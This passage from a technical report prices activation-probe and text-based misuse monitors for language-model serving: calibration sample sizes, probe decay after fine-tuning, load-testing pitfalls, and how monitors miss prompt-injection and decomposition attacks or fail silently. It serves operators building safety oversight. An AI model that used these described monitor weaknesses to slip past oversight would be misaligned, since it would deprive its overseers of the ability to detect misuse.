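Harvesting activations takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues used two H100 GPUs for it. Their training texts contained somewhat less than a million tokens, based on the lengths they report. The Llama-shaped model could process that many in about six GPU-minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Training a probe then took them up to two hours on one A100.

The whole project used about $7,000 of compute, including dataset generation, failed experiments and debugging. Much of that went on text monitors that the researchers trained for comparison. The final training run for an 8-billion-parameter text monitor also took only about two hours on one H100. A probe therefore saves little on training, and unlike a text monitor, it may need retraining when the main model changes.

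An operator also has to choose which layer to probe. Testing every fifth layer of the Llama-shaped model with five-fold cross-validation, which trains five probes per layer on different parts of the data, takes 16 layers × 5 folds = 80 training runs. One harvesting run can supply the hidden states for all of them.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting values, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Choosing a better architecture reduced the error by 3.9 points, from 6.4% to 2.5%.

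They also searched for architectures automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best of about 2,500 architectures had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe that the researchers designed themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. The search took a lot of staff time because the researchers had to run it repeatedly and fix the scoring each time it rewarded the wrong thing.

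Such a search is practical if the hidden states fit in accelerator memory. With a training set of 3,175 prompts of 500 tokens each, one layer of the Llama-shaped model produces 26 GB of hidden states. Training an MLP probe for 1,000 passes takes about 13 seconds at 400 trillion FLOPs per second, so 100 seeds take 22 minutes and 2,500 architectures take about nine hours. GPUs process small matrices inefficiently, so real runs could easily take several times longer.

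### Why long prompts cost 22 times as much

Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to moving data, because the hidden states no longer fitted in accelerator memory.

On the Llama-shaped model, a million-token prompt produces 16.4 GB of hidden states at one layer, so an 80 GB GPU can hold fewer than five such prompts. A hundred of them produce 1.64 TB, which takes 26 seconds to load over a PCIe link at 63 GB/s. At that rate, 1,000 passes would take more than seven hours for loading alone. The researchers therefore switched to smaller batches, so that training needed fewer passes, and wrote their own loading software, which made accelerator use about five times as efficient.

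Training on long prompts brought little benefit. An attention probe trained on them had a test error of 2.38%, only 0.26 percentage points below that of the rolling-window probe, which was trained only on short ones. Because the paper's error bars are wide, an operator should try a better architecture before paying for long-context training.

Storing hidden states can also become a problem when a probe reads many layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes read every layer, recommend regenerating the hidden states during training instead, which requires running the full model throughout.

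### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To estimate the false-alarm rate at a given threshold, the operator needs harmless conversations that were not used in training. Gao gives the minimum number of conversations needed for a guarantee.

Suppose the operator scores m harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and let s be the score that a fraction α of all harmless conversations exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m conversations happened to score below s. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if they are independent, the chance that they all do is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the operator needs

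m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. For small α, the number of cases needed at 95% confidence is close to 3/α.

Setting the threshold at the highest score is risky, because one odd conversation can raise it so high that the probe catches almost nothing. With more cases, the operator can set the threshold at a lower score and keep the same guarantee.

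| False-alarm limit, at 95% confidence | Cases needed, threshold at highest score | Cases needed, threshold at fifth-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |

If the threshold is the fifth-highest of 181 scores, four cases (2.2%) lie above it. An operator who wants to guarantee a rate of at most 5% therefore has to aim well below 5%.

The cases must be independent. Ten attempts by an agent at the same task count as one case, because they are likely to get similar scores. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that uses business software through a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% limit needs 29, so Gao's rule set no threshold, and the monitor therefore raised no alarms.

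The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the calibration cases, and it applies to that traffic on average, not to each group of users. To guarantee 5% for each of ten languages with 95% confidence overall, an operator can set δ to 0.005 for each. That takes 104 cases per language, or 1,040 in total. These numbers don't measure how much misuse the probe will catch, which the operator can only estimate from harmful examples.

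For a chat service, calibration takes little compute. Running 2,995 conversations of 2,000 tokens through the Llama-shaped model costs just over $1, and scoring live traffic without acting on the result costs even less. If misuse is rare, a reviewer only has to read the highest-scoring conversations, because only those affect the threshold. Reading all 2,995 at five minutes each would take about 250 hours. For agents, each case can be a long task, so collecting enough cases may be the harder part.

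### Putting the probe into service

Published projects rarely report what integration costs. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge 14 people who worked on adding probes to Gemini's production systems, but don't say how long they spent. For most operators, writing and testing the capture code will probably cost more than all the training runs.

### What happens when the model changes

A linear probe measures how far a hidden state extends in one direction. Changing the model's weights can rotate the hidden states, so that the same information lies in a different direction. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the probe's weights are (1, 0), and a harmful request produces (2, 0). The request scores 2, above a threshold of 1.5. If an update rotates the hidden states by 60 degrees, the same request produces (1, 1.73) and scores 1, so the probe misses it.

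Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tested the unchanged probes on the updated models after 12 kinds of update. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5).

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, did so in 43% of tests, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model, did so in 54%. In about one in seven tests after either kind of fine-tuning, the AUC fell below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable.

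The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

Retraining the monitor on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information it needed was usually still in the activations. Replacing the model entirely is a bigger change. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probes did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

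An operator should recalibrate the threshold even after an update that leaves AUC unchanged. If every score rises by the same amount, AUC stays the same but the number of alarms goes up.

| Step | Work after a model update |
|---|---|
| Labels | Reuse labels that describe the text; replace those that describe the old model's behaviour |
| Harvesting | Run the labelled texts through the new model |
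| Training | Retrain the chosen architecture, or realign the old probe |
| Calibration | Score a new sample of harmless traffic |
| Integration | Retest; rewrite capture code if the serving engine has changed |

When the monitored model is replaced, labels that describe only the prompt, such as whether it asks for malware, can be reused. A probe that predicts whether the model will refuse needs new labels, because the new model may refuse different requests.

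Refitting a Jacobian lens needs no labels, but it takes 10 to 100 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, far more than retraining a probe on short texts.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the method recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all 111. That is a fairly low standard for a repair, but the method recovered nearly all of the lost AUC for probes that detect personal information and harmful requests.

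If the map is a matrix M, the operator can replace the probe's weights w with Mᵀw in advance, so the repair adds no work during serving. Running a million tokens through both versions of the Llama-shaped model costs about $0.39.

Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, so that an operator could check those first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the model found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods. Its predictions are less useful to an operator who already has labelled test data, because rechecking every probe then takes very little compute.

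### Portable probes

The anchor-based probes of Bakker and Louizos can be moved to a new model without retraining. The operator runs the anchor texts, which need no labels, through the new model once. In their safety tests, transferred probes kept an average of 85% of their above-chance AUC. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. The detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate fell more than AUC did.

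Developing a probe on a small model and then moving it to a larger one may also save money. On MMLU, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one reached an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. MMLU consists of exam questions, so this result may not predict how well a misuse probe would transfer.

Some transfers failed completely. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem reached an AUC of 0.524 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on that model. An operator would not have noticed the failure without labelled tests on the new model.

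The method also needs more computation per token. Its main version reads all layers, so on the Llama-shaped model, comparing one token with 300 anchors takes 197 million multiply-adds, or 0.28% of a forward pass. That is 24,000 times as much as a linear probe needs, and the operator has to capture 80 layers instead of one. For a probe whose labels describe the text, portability mainly saves harvesting and training, which cost only a few dollars. It saves much more when labels depend on the model's behaviour, or when the probe's developers can't see the operator's data.

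### Spreading the cost over traffic

To compare fixed costs with costs per token, divide them by the traffic they cover:

fixed cost per token = F / T,

where F is the cost of one refit and T is the number of tokens served before the next. The first version costs more than a refit, and the operator can spread that extra cost over the monitor's whole life.

Suppose the model changes every 90 days and each refit takes 100 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The compute cost is small enough to ignore, so F, the cost of each refit, is about $10,000.

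| | Small deployment | Large deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Tokens between refits | 9 billion | 9 trillion |
| Fixed cost per million tokens | $1.11 | $0.0011 |
| GPU cost of serving the model for 90 days | $17,300 | $1.75 million |
| Refit as a share of GPU cost | 58% | 0.6% |

The small deployment runs on one rented four-GPU server, which costs $2 per GPU-hour and is mostly idle. The large one costs $0.19 per million tokens, the same price as in the replay example. That price is probably too low for a service that generates long answers.

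A probe that is almost free for a large company can therefore be a major expense for a small one. Running an 8-billion-parameter text monitor on every token would cost about $0.022 in compute per million tokens. If the text monitor never needed refitting, the probe would be cheaper only above 450 billion tokens between refits, or 5 billion a day. If automatic realignment cut the staff time per refit to five hours, that threshold would fall to 250 million tokens a day.

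Fine-tuning services are a difficult case because T counts only the tokens served by the version of the model that the probe was fitted to. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 customers' LoRA versions, each processing a million tokens a day. Refitting by hand would cost $111 per million tokens, even though the provider serves a billion tokens a day in total. Automatic realignment would cost about $0.19 in compute per version, plus one shared run of the original model. A 1% false-alarm guarantee for each version would still require 299 independent harmless conversations from each customer, which is less than a day's traffic at 2,000 tokens per conversation.

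## Measuring the total cost under load

Most published overheads for activation monitors were measured on models much smaller than the Llama-shaped one, so an operator has to measure the total overhead on its own servers. The most informative test is to turn on one part of the monitor at a time, under production-like traffic, and measure how many requests the server can still handle within its latency limits.

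### One stage at a time

The operator runs the same traffic six times and adds one stage in each run.

| Run | What the operator switches on | What the difference from the previous run prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No monitor | The engine exactly as in production | – |
| 2. Capture | Copies of hidden states into a GPU buffer, which the next step overwrites | Extra GPU operations and buffer memory |
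| 3. Scoring | The probe or lens, with its scores unused | The monitor's arithmetic and parameters |
| 4. Export | Transfer of scores or hidden states to the host, which discards them | Link bandwidth, staging memory, host processor time |
| 5. Storage | Writing the exported data to a database | Disks, and delays when the database falls behind |
| 6. Action | The threshold, the second classifier, and holding or blocking answers | Extra inference and waiting time for users |

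If the probe runs on another machine, export comes before scoring. The order affects how the total splits between the stages, because they share resources. Scoring can appear to add no delay while it uses time the GPU would otherwise spend waiting for memory, but it can slow the engine once another stage uses the same time. The difference between run 1 and run 6 is the figure to use when deciding whether to deploy the monitor. The differences between consecutive runs show which stage to optimise.

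Every run has to do the same work. Capturing activations can change rounding, which can change an answer's text and length, so in runs 1 to 5 the operator should force each answer to a recorded length. In run 6, blocked answers end early, which makes the server look faster. Repeating run 6 with blocked answers generated in full separates this effect from the monitor's overhead.

The engine's settings also have to match between the runs with and without the monitor. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared vLLM and SGLang under their default settings. With long prompts, vLLM's median time to first token was 64 times SGLang's. Only SGLang used chunked prefill by default, and matching that setting removed 78% of the difference in capacity where the difference was largest. Installing a monitor can change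 such a setting without anyone noticing, so the operator should compare the settings in the engine's startup log rather than those on the command line.

Because capture can stop without an error, the operator should check that the monitor worked during the run before reading any timings. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that measure errors in a model's KV cache while it serves requests. The researchers first check that a tool covered the layers it was meant to read, and then that its values are plausible. In their tests, one tool was attached to a code path that the model never used, and the run finished normally but produced a wrong number.

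### Realistic load

The best load is a recording of the operator's own traffic, with its arrival times. Public recordings of production traffic show how much depends on the service. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, give these lengths in tokens:

| Recording | Median prompt | 99th-percentile prompt | Median answer | 99th-percentile answer |
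|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, coding | 1,928 | 7,685 | 8 | 276 |
| Azure, conversation | 928 | 6,683 | 41 | 694 |
| Mooncake (Kimi chatbot) | 6,345 | 61,616 | 30 | 898 |

The ShareGPT conversations that Yu and colleagues used in their tests had short prompts and much longer answers, which averaged 549 tokens. Testing on these conversations could therefore understate the cost of an export design for a coding assistant.

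The load generator should send each request at its scheduled time, whether or not earlier ones have finished. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) explains that if each simulated user waits for an answer before sending the next request, an overloaded server receives less traffic, and its slowest responses look acceptably fast. A monitor that slows the server would reduce the test load in the same way.

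The load generator can also be too slow. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026), Chandrasekar and Kramberger found that vLLM's benchmarking tool reached only 146 requests per second when asked for 1,000. Single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds of delay, although the simulated server answered almost instantly. Such a bottleneck hides the cost of a monitor because the generator limits the request rate whether or not the monitor is running. Before measuring the monitor, the operator can test the generator against a simulated server.

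The test should include cache hits because they reduce both the engine's work and the number of new hidden states. The operator should keep conversation turns in their original order and report the share of prompt tokens that came from the cache in each run. If the monitor's memory use lowers that share, the extra prefill counts toward the monitor's overhead. CUDA graphs, compilation and sampling settings should also match production. Chandrasekar and Kramberger measured 21% higher throughput at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, than at 0.7.

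The request rate then rises in steps until the server is saturated, and the steps have to be small near that point. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) reports a median time to first token of 91 ms with 200 simultaneous users and 12 seconds with 500. It includes no tests in between, so its results don't show where the server reached its limit. Steps of 10% would similarly miss the effect of a monitor that lowers goodput by 6%.

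### What to record

Liu recommends setting the latency limits first and then measuring goodput at the 99th percentile, the latency that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed.

At every request rate, the operator should record the median and 99th percentile of both latencies. The operator should also record the gaps between individual tokens, since Agrawal and colleagues show that two systems can have the same average time per output token while one of them repeatedly stalls. A monitor that pauses the engine to empty a full buffer would cause this kind of stall.

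Chandrasekar and Kramberger instead recommend dividing a request's total time by the number of tokens in its answer, which gives a single number that includes waiting and prefill. This is convenient for comparing services, but it can hide the delay a monitor adds. A check that delays the first token by 500 ms adds only 1 ms per token to a 500-token answer. Agrawal and colleagues object to the measure for this reason, and an operator who uses it should also report the separate latencies.

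The remaining measurements show where a slowdown comes from:

- the largest batch and peak GPU memory, along with how often the engine removes requests to free memory;
- bytes moved from the GPU to the host and across the network, and bytes written to storage;
- host processor use, because copying threads can compete with the threads that schedule requests;
- energy per completed request, because a monitor that uses idle arithmetic units draws power even when it causes no delay.

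*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records requests and hardware readings against the same clock, so that latency, GPU use and energy can be assigned to each phase of an AI agent's work. A monitoring test could use the same method to measure them for each stage of monitoring.

### Errors that hide costs

**Counting only arithmetic** leaves out copies, memory and start-up times, which make up practically the whole cost of a linear probe on the accelerator.

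Testing one request at a time can miss the time that a monitor's arithmetic adds under load. In Liu's model of a decode step, memory reads and arithmetic can overlap, so the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Suppose the four-GPU server uses H100s, which read 3.35 TB/s each. With one request, reading the weights takes about 10.5 ms, and a Jacobian lens that scores the whole vocabulary at 43 layers adds 4% to the reading time. With a full batch of 201 requests, reading the weights and KV cache takes 20.3 ms. The lens raises the arithmetic time from 17.6 ms to 29.7 ms, which makes the step 46% longer, about eleven times the overhead with one request.

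Testing with a single request can also overstate the cost. Wei and colleagues' tool more than doubled the running time with one request in flight and CUDA graphs off. Under concurrent load, the GPU did other work while the tool ran on the host, and reading one call in 64 lowered throughput by only 3.9%.

Reporting only medians hides delays that affect a minority of users. When Wei and colleagues read one call in 16, throughput fell by 19.6%, but the 99th-percentile time to first token rose by 140.8%. Reporting only the highest percentile can also hide differences. Agrawal and colleagues describe two engines, one of which was faster at the 99th percentile but slower around the 90th. Measuring a 99th percentile reliably also takes many requests. Yu and colleagues reported medians from online runs that lasted 30 seconds. At 16 requests per second, each run contained about 480 requests, so the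 slowest 1% would be about five requests.

**Short runs** hide a growing queue. If requests arrive at rate λ and the server can handle only μ, the queue grows by λ − μ requests per second. A request that arrives after t seconds then waits about

(λ − μ) × t / μ.

If a monitor leaves capacity 4% below the arrival rate, a request that arrives after 30 seconds waits 1.25 seconds, and one that arrives after ten minutes waits 25 seconds. Anwar and Keshvadi found that a queue model with a 4.4% capacity shortfall reproduced a many-fold difference in latency between their two engines, and that the difference grew with the length of the run. A latency ratio measured near saturation is therefore of little use unless the throughput is also reported. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026), a study of ways to divide serving work between GPUs, rejects a request rate as unsustainable if the queue keeps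 growing during the test.

A short run can also end before the KV cache fills up. Liu warns that until then, the engine doesn't have to remove any requests and finds more prompts in the cache than it will later. At 10,000 tokens per second, filling the four-GPU server's pool of 403,000 tokens takes at least 40 seconds. The operator should start measuring only once the pool is full.

Run 1, the baseline, has to be the fastest configuration that the operator would actually use without a monitor. If a monitor needs eager execution and the operator also runs the baseline without CUDA graphs, the comparison leaves out most of the slowdown the monitor causes.

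A load test that leaves out the action a monitor triggers can miss the largest cost. At the 5.5% escalation rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured, sending escalated conversations to an 8-billion-parameter text monitor adds about 0.6% to the main model's computation. That is about 50,000 times what a linear probe adds. A load test also cannot measure the review work and wrong interventions that Gao counts as costs. The operator has to estimate those from the alarm rate per task in a trial on real traffic.

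### How many repetitions a small difference needs

Two runs with identical settings give different results, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) measures this spread. Olympio and colleagues measured it for the median time to first token over five repetitions. It averaged 15.2% when tests ran concurrently and 2.2% when they ran one at a time, with a warm-up before each run, a pause after it, and a fresh server for each prompt length.

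To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about

n = 16 × (CV / d)²

runs with the monitor and as many without it, where CV is the coefficient of variation.

| Difference to detect | Runs of each kind, CV 15.2% | Runs of each kind, CV 2.2% | Pairs of runs, if differences vary by 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 100 | 3 | 1 |
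| 1% | about 3,600 | 76 | 2 |
| 0.5% | about 14,500 | 304 | 8 |
| 0.1% | about 360,000 | about 7,600 | about 200 |

The formula is too optimistic when the number of runs is very small, so at least five runs are sensible in any case. Throughput may vary less than the time to first token, so the operator should calculate the spread of each separately from repeated runs without a monitor. The spread also depends on the load. Wei and colleagues found that using the largest spread from any setting for every setting would have made a serious slowdown look like noise.

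The last column shows the advantage of pairing. The operator replays the same prompts and arrival times with and without the monitor, back to back, and analyses the difference within each pair. Whatever affects both runs equally cancels out. The number of pairs is about 8 × (s / d)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 0.5% in the table is an assumption. Both runs in a pair should use the same machine, and the configuration that goes first should alternate from pair to pair. When Anwar and Keshvadi rebuilt an unchanged engine on a new cluster days later, its latencies differed by 0.5–11.7%, enough to hide the overhead of most probes.

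Pairing works less well for agents, whose later requests depend on earlier results. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports two runs with identical user requests, arrival times and random seeds. The second run had 65% less total queuing delay and 25% lower average latency. Replaying a recorded sequence of model calls removes this variation, but the agents no longer react to delays as they would in production.

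End-to-end tests are impractical for measuring a difference of a few hundredths of a per cent. The operator can instead time the monitor's GPU operations with a profiler, and use the load test to set an upper limit on the overhead, such as "less than 0.5%". A result within the noise doesn't mean that the overhead is zero. Wei and colleagues measured a 3.9% loss of throughput that was within the noise of their test, but a real loss of that size would require 41 more accelerators on a fleet of 1,000.

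### From goodput to money

The extra accelerator cost per request is

price × (1 / goodput with monitor − 1 / goodput without),

where the price is per accelerator-second and goodput is in requests per second per accelerator. Olympio and colleagues give a price of $3.07 an hour for an Azure server with one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. If a monitor lowers goodput from 2 to 1.88 requests per second, the extra cost is

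($3.07 / 3,600) × (1/1.88 − 1/2) = $0.000027,

or about $27 per million requests, on top of the $426 that serving them already costs.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 accelerators is fully used at the busiest hour and a monitor lowers its throughput by 6%. The operator then needs 1,000 / 0.94, or about 1,064, accelerators to serve the same traffic. At $3.07 an hour each and 730 hours a month, the extra 64 cost about $143,000 a month. If only arithmetic operations are counted, a linear probe needs 1/8.5 million of the fleet's computation, or 26 cents a month at the same price.

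The 6% loss of goodput is an assumption. Yu and colleagues report a 6% average increase in latency from exporting all layers in moderate online traffic, but the loss of goodput at saturation could be larger or smaller. A one-layer probe that runs inside the CUDA graph should reduce goodput much less. If the fleet has spare capacity at its busiest hour, the loss adds no cost.

### A cost sheet for three designs

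The sheet below covers a service that runs the Llama-shaped model on one billion tokens a day, in 2,000-token conversations. At $3.07 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion FLOPs per second, the model itself costs about $9,000 a month to run. An A100 can't reach that speed, so the real GPU costs would be higher. "Measured" entries come from published tests, all on smaller models. "Computed" entries are calculated from the model's dimensions and the rates and prices assumed in earlier examples. The lens design stores the ten highest-ranked words for each token at each layer, using 8 bytes per word.

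| Entry | One-layer linear probe, scored on the GPU | All 80 layers exported and stored | Jacobian lens, whole vocabulary, 43 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arithmetic per token | 0.00001% (computed) | Depends on the monitor that reads the data (unknown) | 69% (computed) |
| Loss of throughput | 0.6–1.4% (measured, 8–32 billion parameters) | Unknown at saturation | 32–41% (computed) |
| Increase in time per output token | 0.02%, capture only (computed) | Under 10% in light to moderate traffic (measured, 4–14 billion parameters) | 4–46%, depending on batch size (computed) |
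| 99th-percentile time to first token | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPU memory | 134 MB (computed) | 8 GB (computed) | 5.9 GB (computed) |
| Largest batch, 201 without a monitor | 201 (computed) | 189 (computed) | 192 (computed) |
| Data leaving the GPUs at 10,000 tokens/s | 40 KB/s (computed) | 13.1 GB/s (computed) | 34 MB/s (computed) |
| Storage for 30 days, per month | $3 (computed) | $950,000 (computed) | $2,500 (computed) |
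| Host processor use | Unknown | 7 cores for encryption (computed); the rest unknown | Unknown |
| Extra energy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Extra GPU cost per month | $50–130 (computed from the measured loss) | Unknown; $570 if the loss is 6% | $4,100–6,200 (computed) |
| Second classifier, per month | $56 at a 5.5% escalation rate (computed) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human review, per month | 625 hours if staff read every refusal, at a 0.05% refusal rate (computed) | Unknown | Unknown |

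An operator can choose between these designs without filling every gap. Storing activations from all layers for a month costs about a hundred times as much as running the model, so a precise figure for the GPU slowdown would hardly matter. For the one-layer probe, review hours cost more than any hardware entry at any realistic wage, so a trial that measures the alarm rate is more useful than a more precise throughput figure.

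## Probes, text monitors and cascades compared

Text monitors take far more computation than probes, but the best ones are somewhat more accurate. An operator who can read hidden states may therefore want to score all traffic with a probe and use a text monitor only for the few per cent of conversations on which the probe's score is unclear.

### What a text monitor costs

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, price a text monitor by the tokens it reads and writes. For one conversation, the cost is

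p_in × (tokens read, summed over all checks) + p_out × S × (tokens written, summed over all checks),

where p_in and p_out are the prices of one token read and one token written, and S is the number of answers that the operator samples and averages at each check. A monitor that looks only at finished conversations makes one check per conversation. One that has to stop an agent before it acts may make a check after every message.

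Repeated checks are expensive if the monitor reads the whole conversation each time. With N messages of ℓ tokens each, the first check reads ℓ tokens, the second 2ℓ, and the last Nℓ. The total is

ℓ × (1 + 2 + … + N) = ℓ × N(N + 1) / 2,

so a conversation with twice as many messages costs about four times as much to monitor. One agent run in the benchmark has 72 messages. If each has 200 tokens (an assumed figure), the text monitor reads the following:

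| What the text monitor reads | Tokens read | Multiple of the conversation's length |
|---|---|---|
| Each new message alone | 14,400 | 1 |
| The whole conversation, at every tenth message | 56,000 | 3.9 |
| The whole conversation, at every message | 525,600 | 36.5 |

In the last case, an 8-billion-parameter text monitor uses about four times the computation that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-shaped model needs to process the conversation once. A probe avoids this growth because it scores each hidden state once and keeps a running total.

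Prefix caching can remove most of the rereading. If the monitor's instructions come first and its question comes last, each check needs a forward pass over only the new message and the question, because the monitor's engine has already processed the earlier text. The operator then has to keep the monitor's KV cache between messages. For this conversation, Llama Guard 3 would need 1.9 GB, possibly for minutes while the agent waits for a tool, while a probe with ten attention heads would need to keep 20 numbers.

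Checking less often also saves tokens, but the monitor may then be too late. Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each harmful run, from the agent's first harmful step to the action that achieves the attacker's goal. The median window is 10 messages long in decomposition attacks, where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. It is 2 messages long in prompt injections, where the attacker hides instructions in an email or other tool output. A check at every tenth message would fall inside about one in five 2-message windows.

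The tokens the monitor writes can cost even more than those it reads. Pramod and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning multiplied output tokens by 38 to 113, and accuracy fell slightly for all four prompts. On Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it multiplied output tokens by 49 to 80 and raised AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036.

Reasoning can also make a monitor fail without causing an error. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on reasoning before it could write a score, and the scoring software recorded the lowest score instead. Output rose from about 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per conversation, while AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. Counting the monitor's distinct scores is a simple way to detect this failure. In that test, the number fell from 303 to 10.

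### What the extra reading buys

Reading the whole conversation improves detection, but how the operator words the question can matter more. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. These are the results for three of them on Gemma 4 26B-A4B:

| Text the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
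| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Whole conversation | The intent of the tasks so far | 0.960 | 0.521 |

The last monitor does little better than chance on injections because the harmless transcripts also contain injected instructions. The agent ignores those instructions, but a monitor that rates the conversation's content still reacts to them. An operator could pay for the monitor to read all that text and get almost no help in detecting injections.

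A smaller text monitor can replace a larger one to save money, but only for some threats. On decomposition attacks, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that read the whole conversation and rated its intent reached an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.963 for the 27-billion-parameter version. On injections, where both models rated the agent's actions, the smaller one reached only 0.814, compared with 0.984 for the larger one.

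Monitors with high AUCs can also have problems with thresholds and timing. The researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations, a high rate for a service that blocks answers. With a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of these three monitors and two threats had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations received the top score. On decomposition attacks, monitors that rated the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the harm window in only 33–50% of harmful runs. Most of the other first alarms came before the window, often on preparation such as drafting a phishing email, so the benchmark probably makes these monitors look worse than they are.

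### Accuracy of probes and text monitors

Pramod and colleagues left out monitors that read activations, so their results don't show how well a probe would do on these transcripts. Other studies compare probes and text monitors directly.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate text classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. They measured how many harmful prompts each monitor caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. Their better linear probes performed about as well as a classifier that uses 2% of the main model's compute. The mean-pooled probe did worse than their smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%. A probe can replace a small text monitor with almost no extra compute, but it can't replace one that uses 25% of the main model's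 compute. The comparison used attacks aimed at other systems, and the researchers warn that probes might perform worse against attackers who target them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is more favourable to probes. The researchers' selected rolling-window probe had a test error of 2.64%, weighted to count false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two general language models that they prompted to act as text monitors, and as better than the smaller Flash Lite. These results may differ from Anthropic's partly because Anthropic trained its text classifiers specifically for the task.

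*When Do Model Internals Help?* compares probes on Qwen2.5-32B with two specialised text monitors: a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter monitor. The test responses came from two known jailbreaks. The researchers set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate, first for complete responses and then for responses that the monitor scored repeatedly during generation.

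| Monitor | AUC, complete responses | Caught / false alarms, complete responses | Caught / false alarms, during generation | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.982 | 98.6% / 19.0% | 90.8% / 8.1% | 29% of the response |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% / 12.2% | 91.3% / 1.7% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% / 6.2% | 57.5% / 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% / 5.6% | 94.8% / 5.8% | 3% |

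On complete responses, the AUCs differed by only 0.01 to 0.03, but the probes raised two to three times as many false alarms as the text monitors. For an operator who pays for every alarm, the extra false alarms could easily cost more than the probes save in compute. Some of them may be due to the thresholds, which the researchers set using only 51 safe responses.

During generation, the rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms, but Qwen3Guard caught more harmful responses and flagged them much earlier. The fine-tuned monitor missed over 40% of harmful responses when it had to judge them piece by piece, which shows the risk of choosing a monitor by its accuracy on finished text.

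### Probes on another model's output

When an operator has to replay another model's text to obtain hidden states, a probe loses its cost advantage and may also lose accuracy. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tests the effect on accuracy with responses from two smaller models, replayed through Qwen2.5-32B. The mean-pooled probe's AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.844 on responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and to 0.784 on those from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. The rolling probe fell less, to 0.962 and 0.887. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor that doesn't need the larger model, scored higher than both probes on the same responses, at 0.978 and 0.916.

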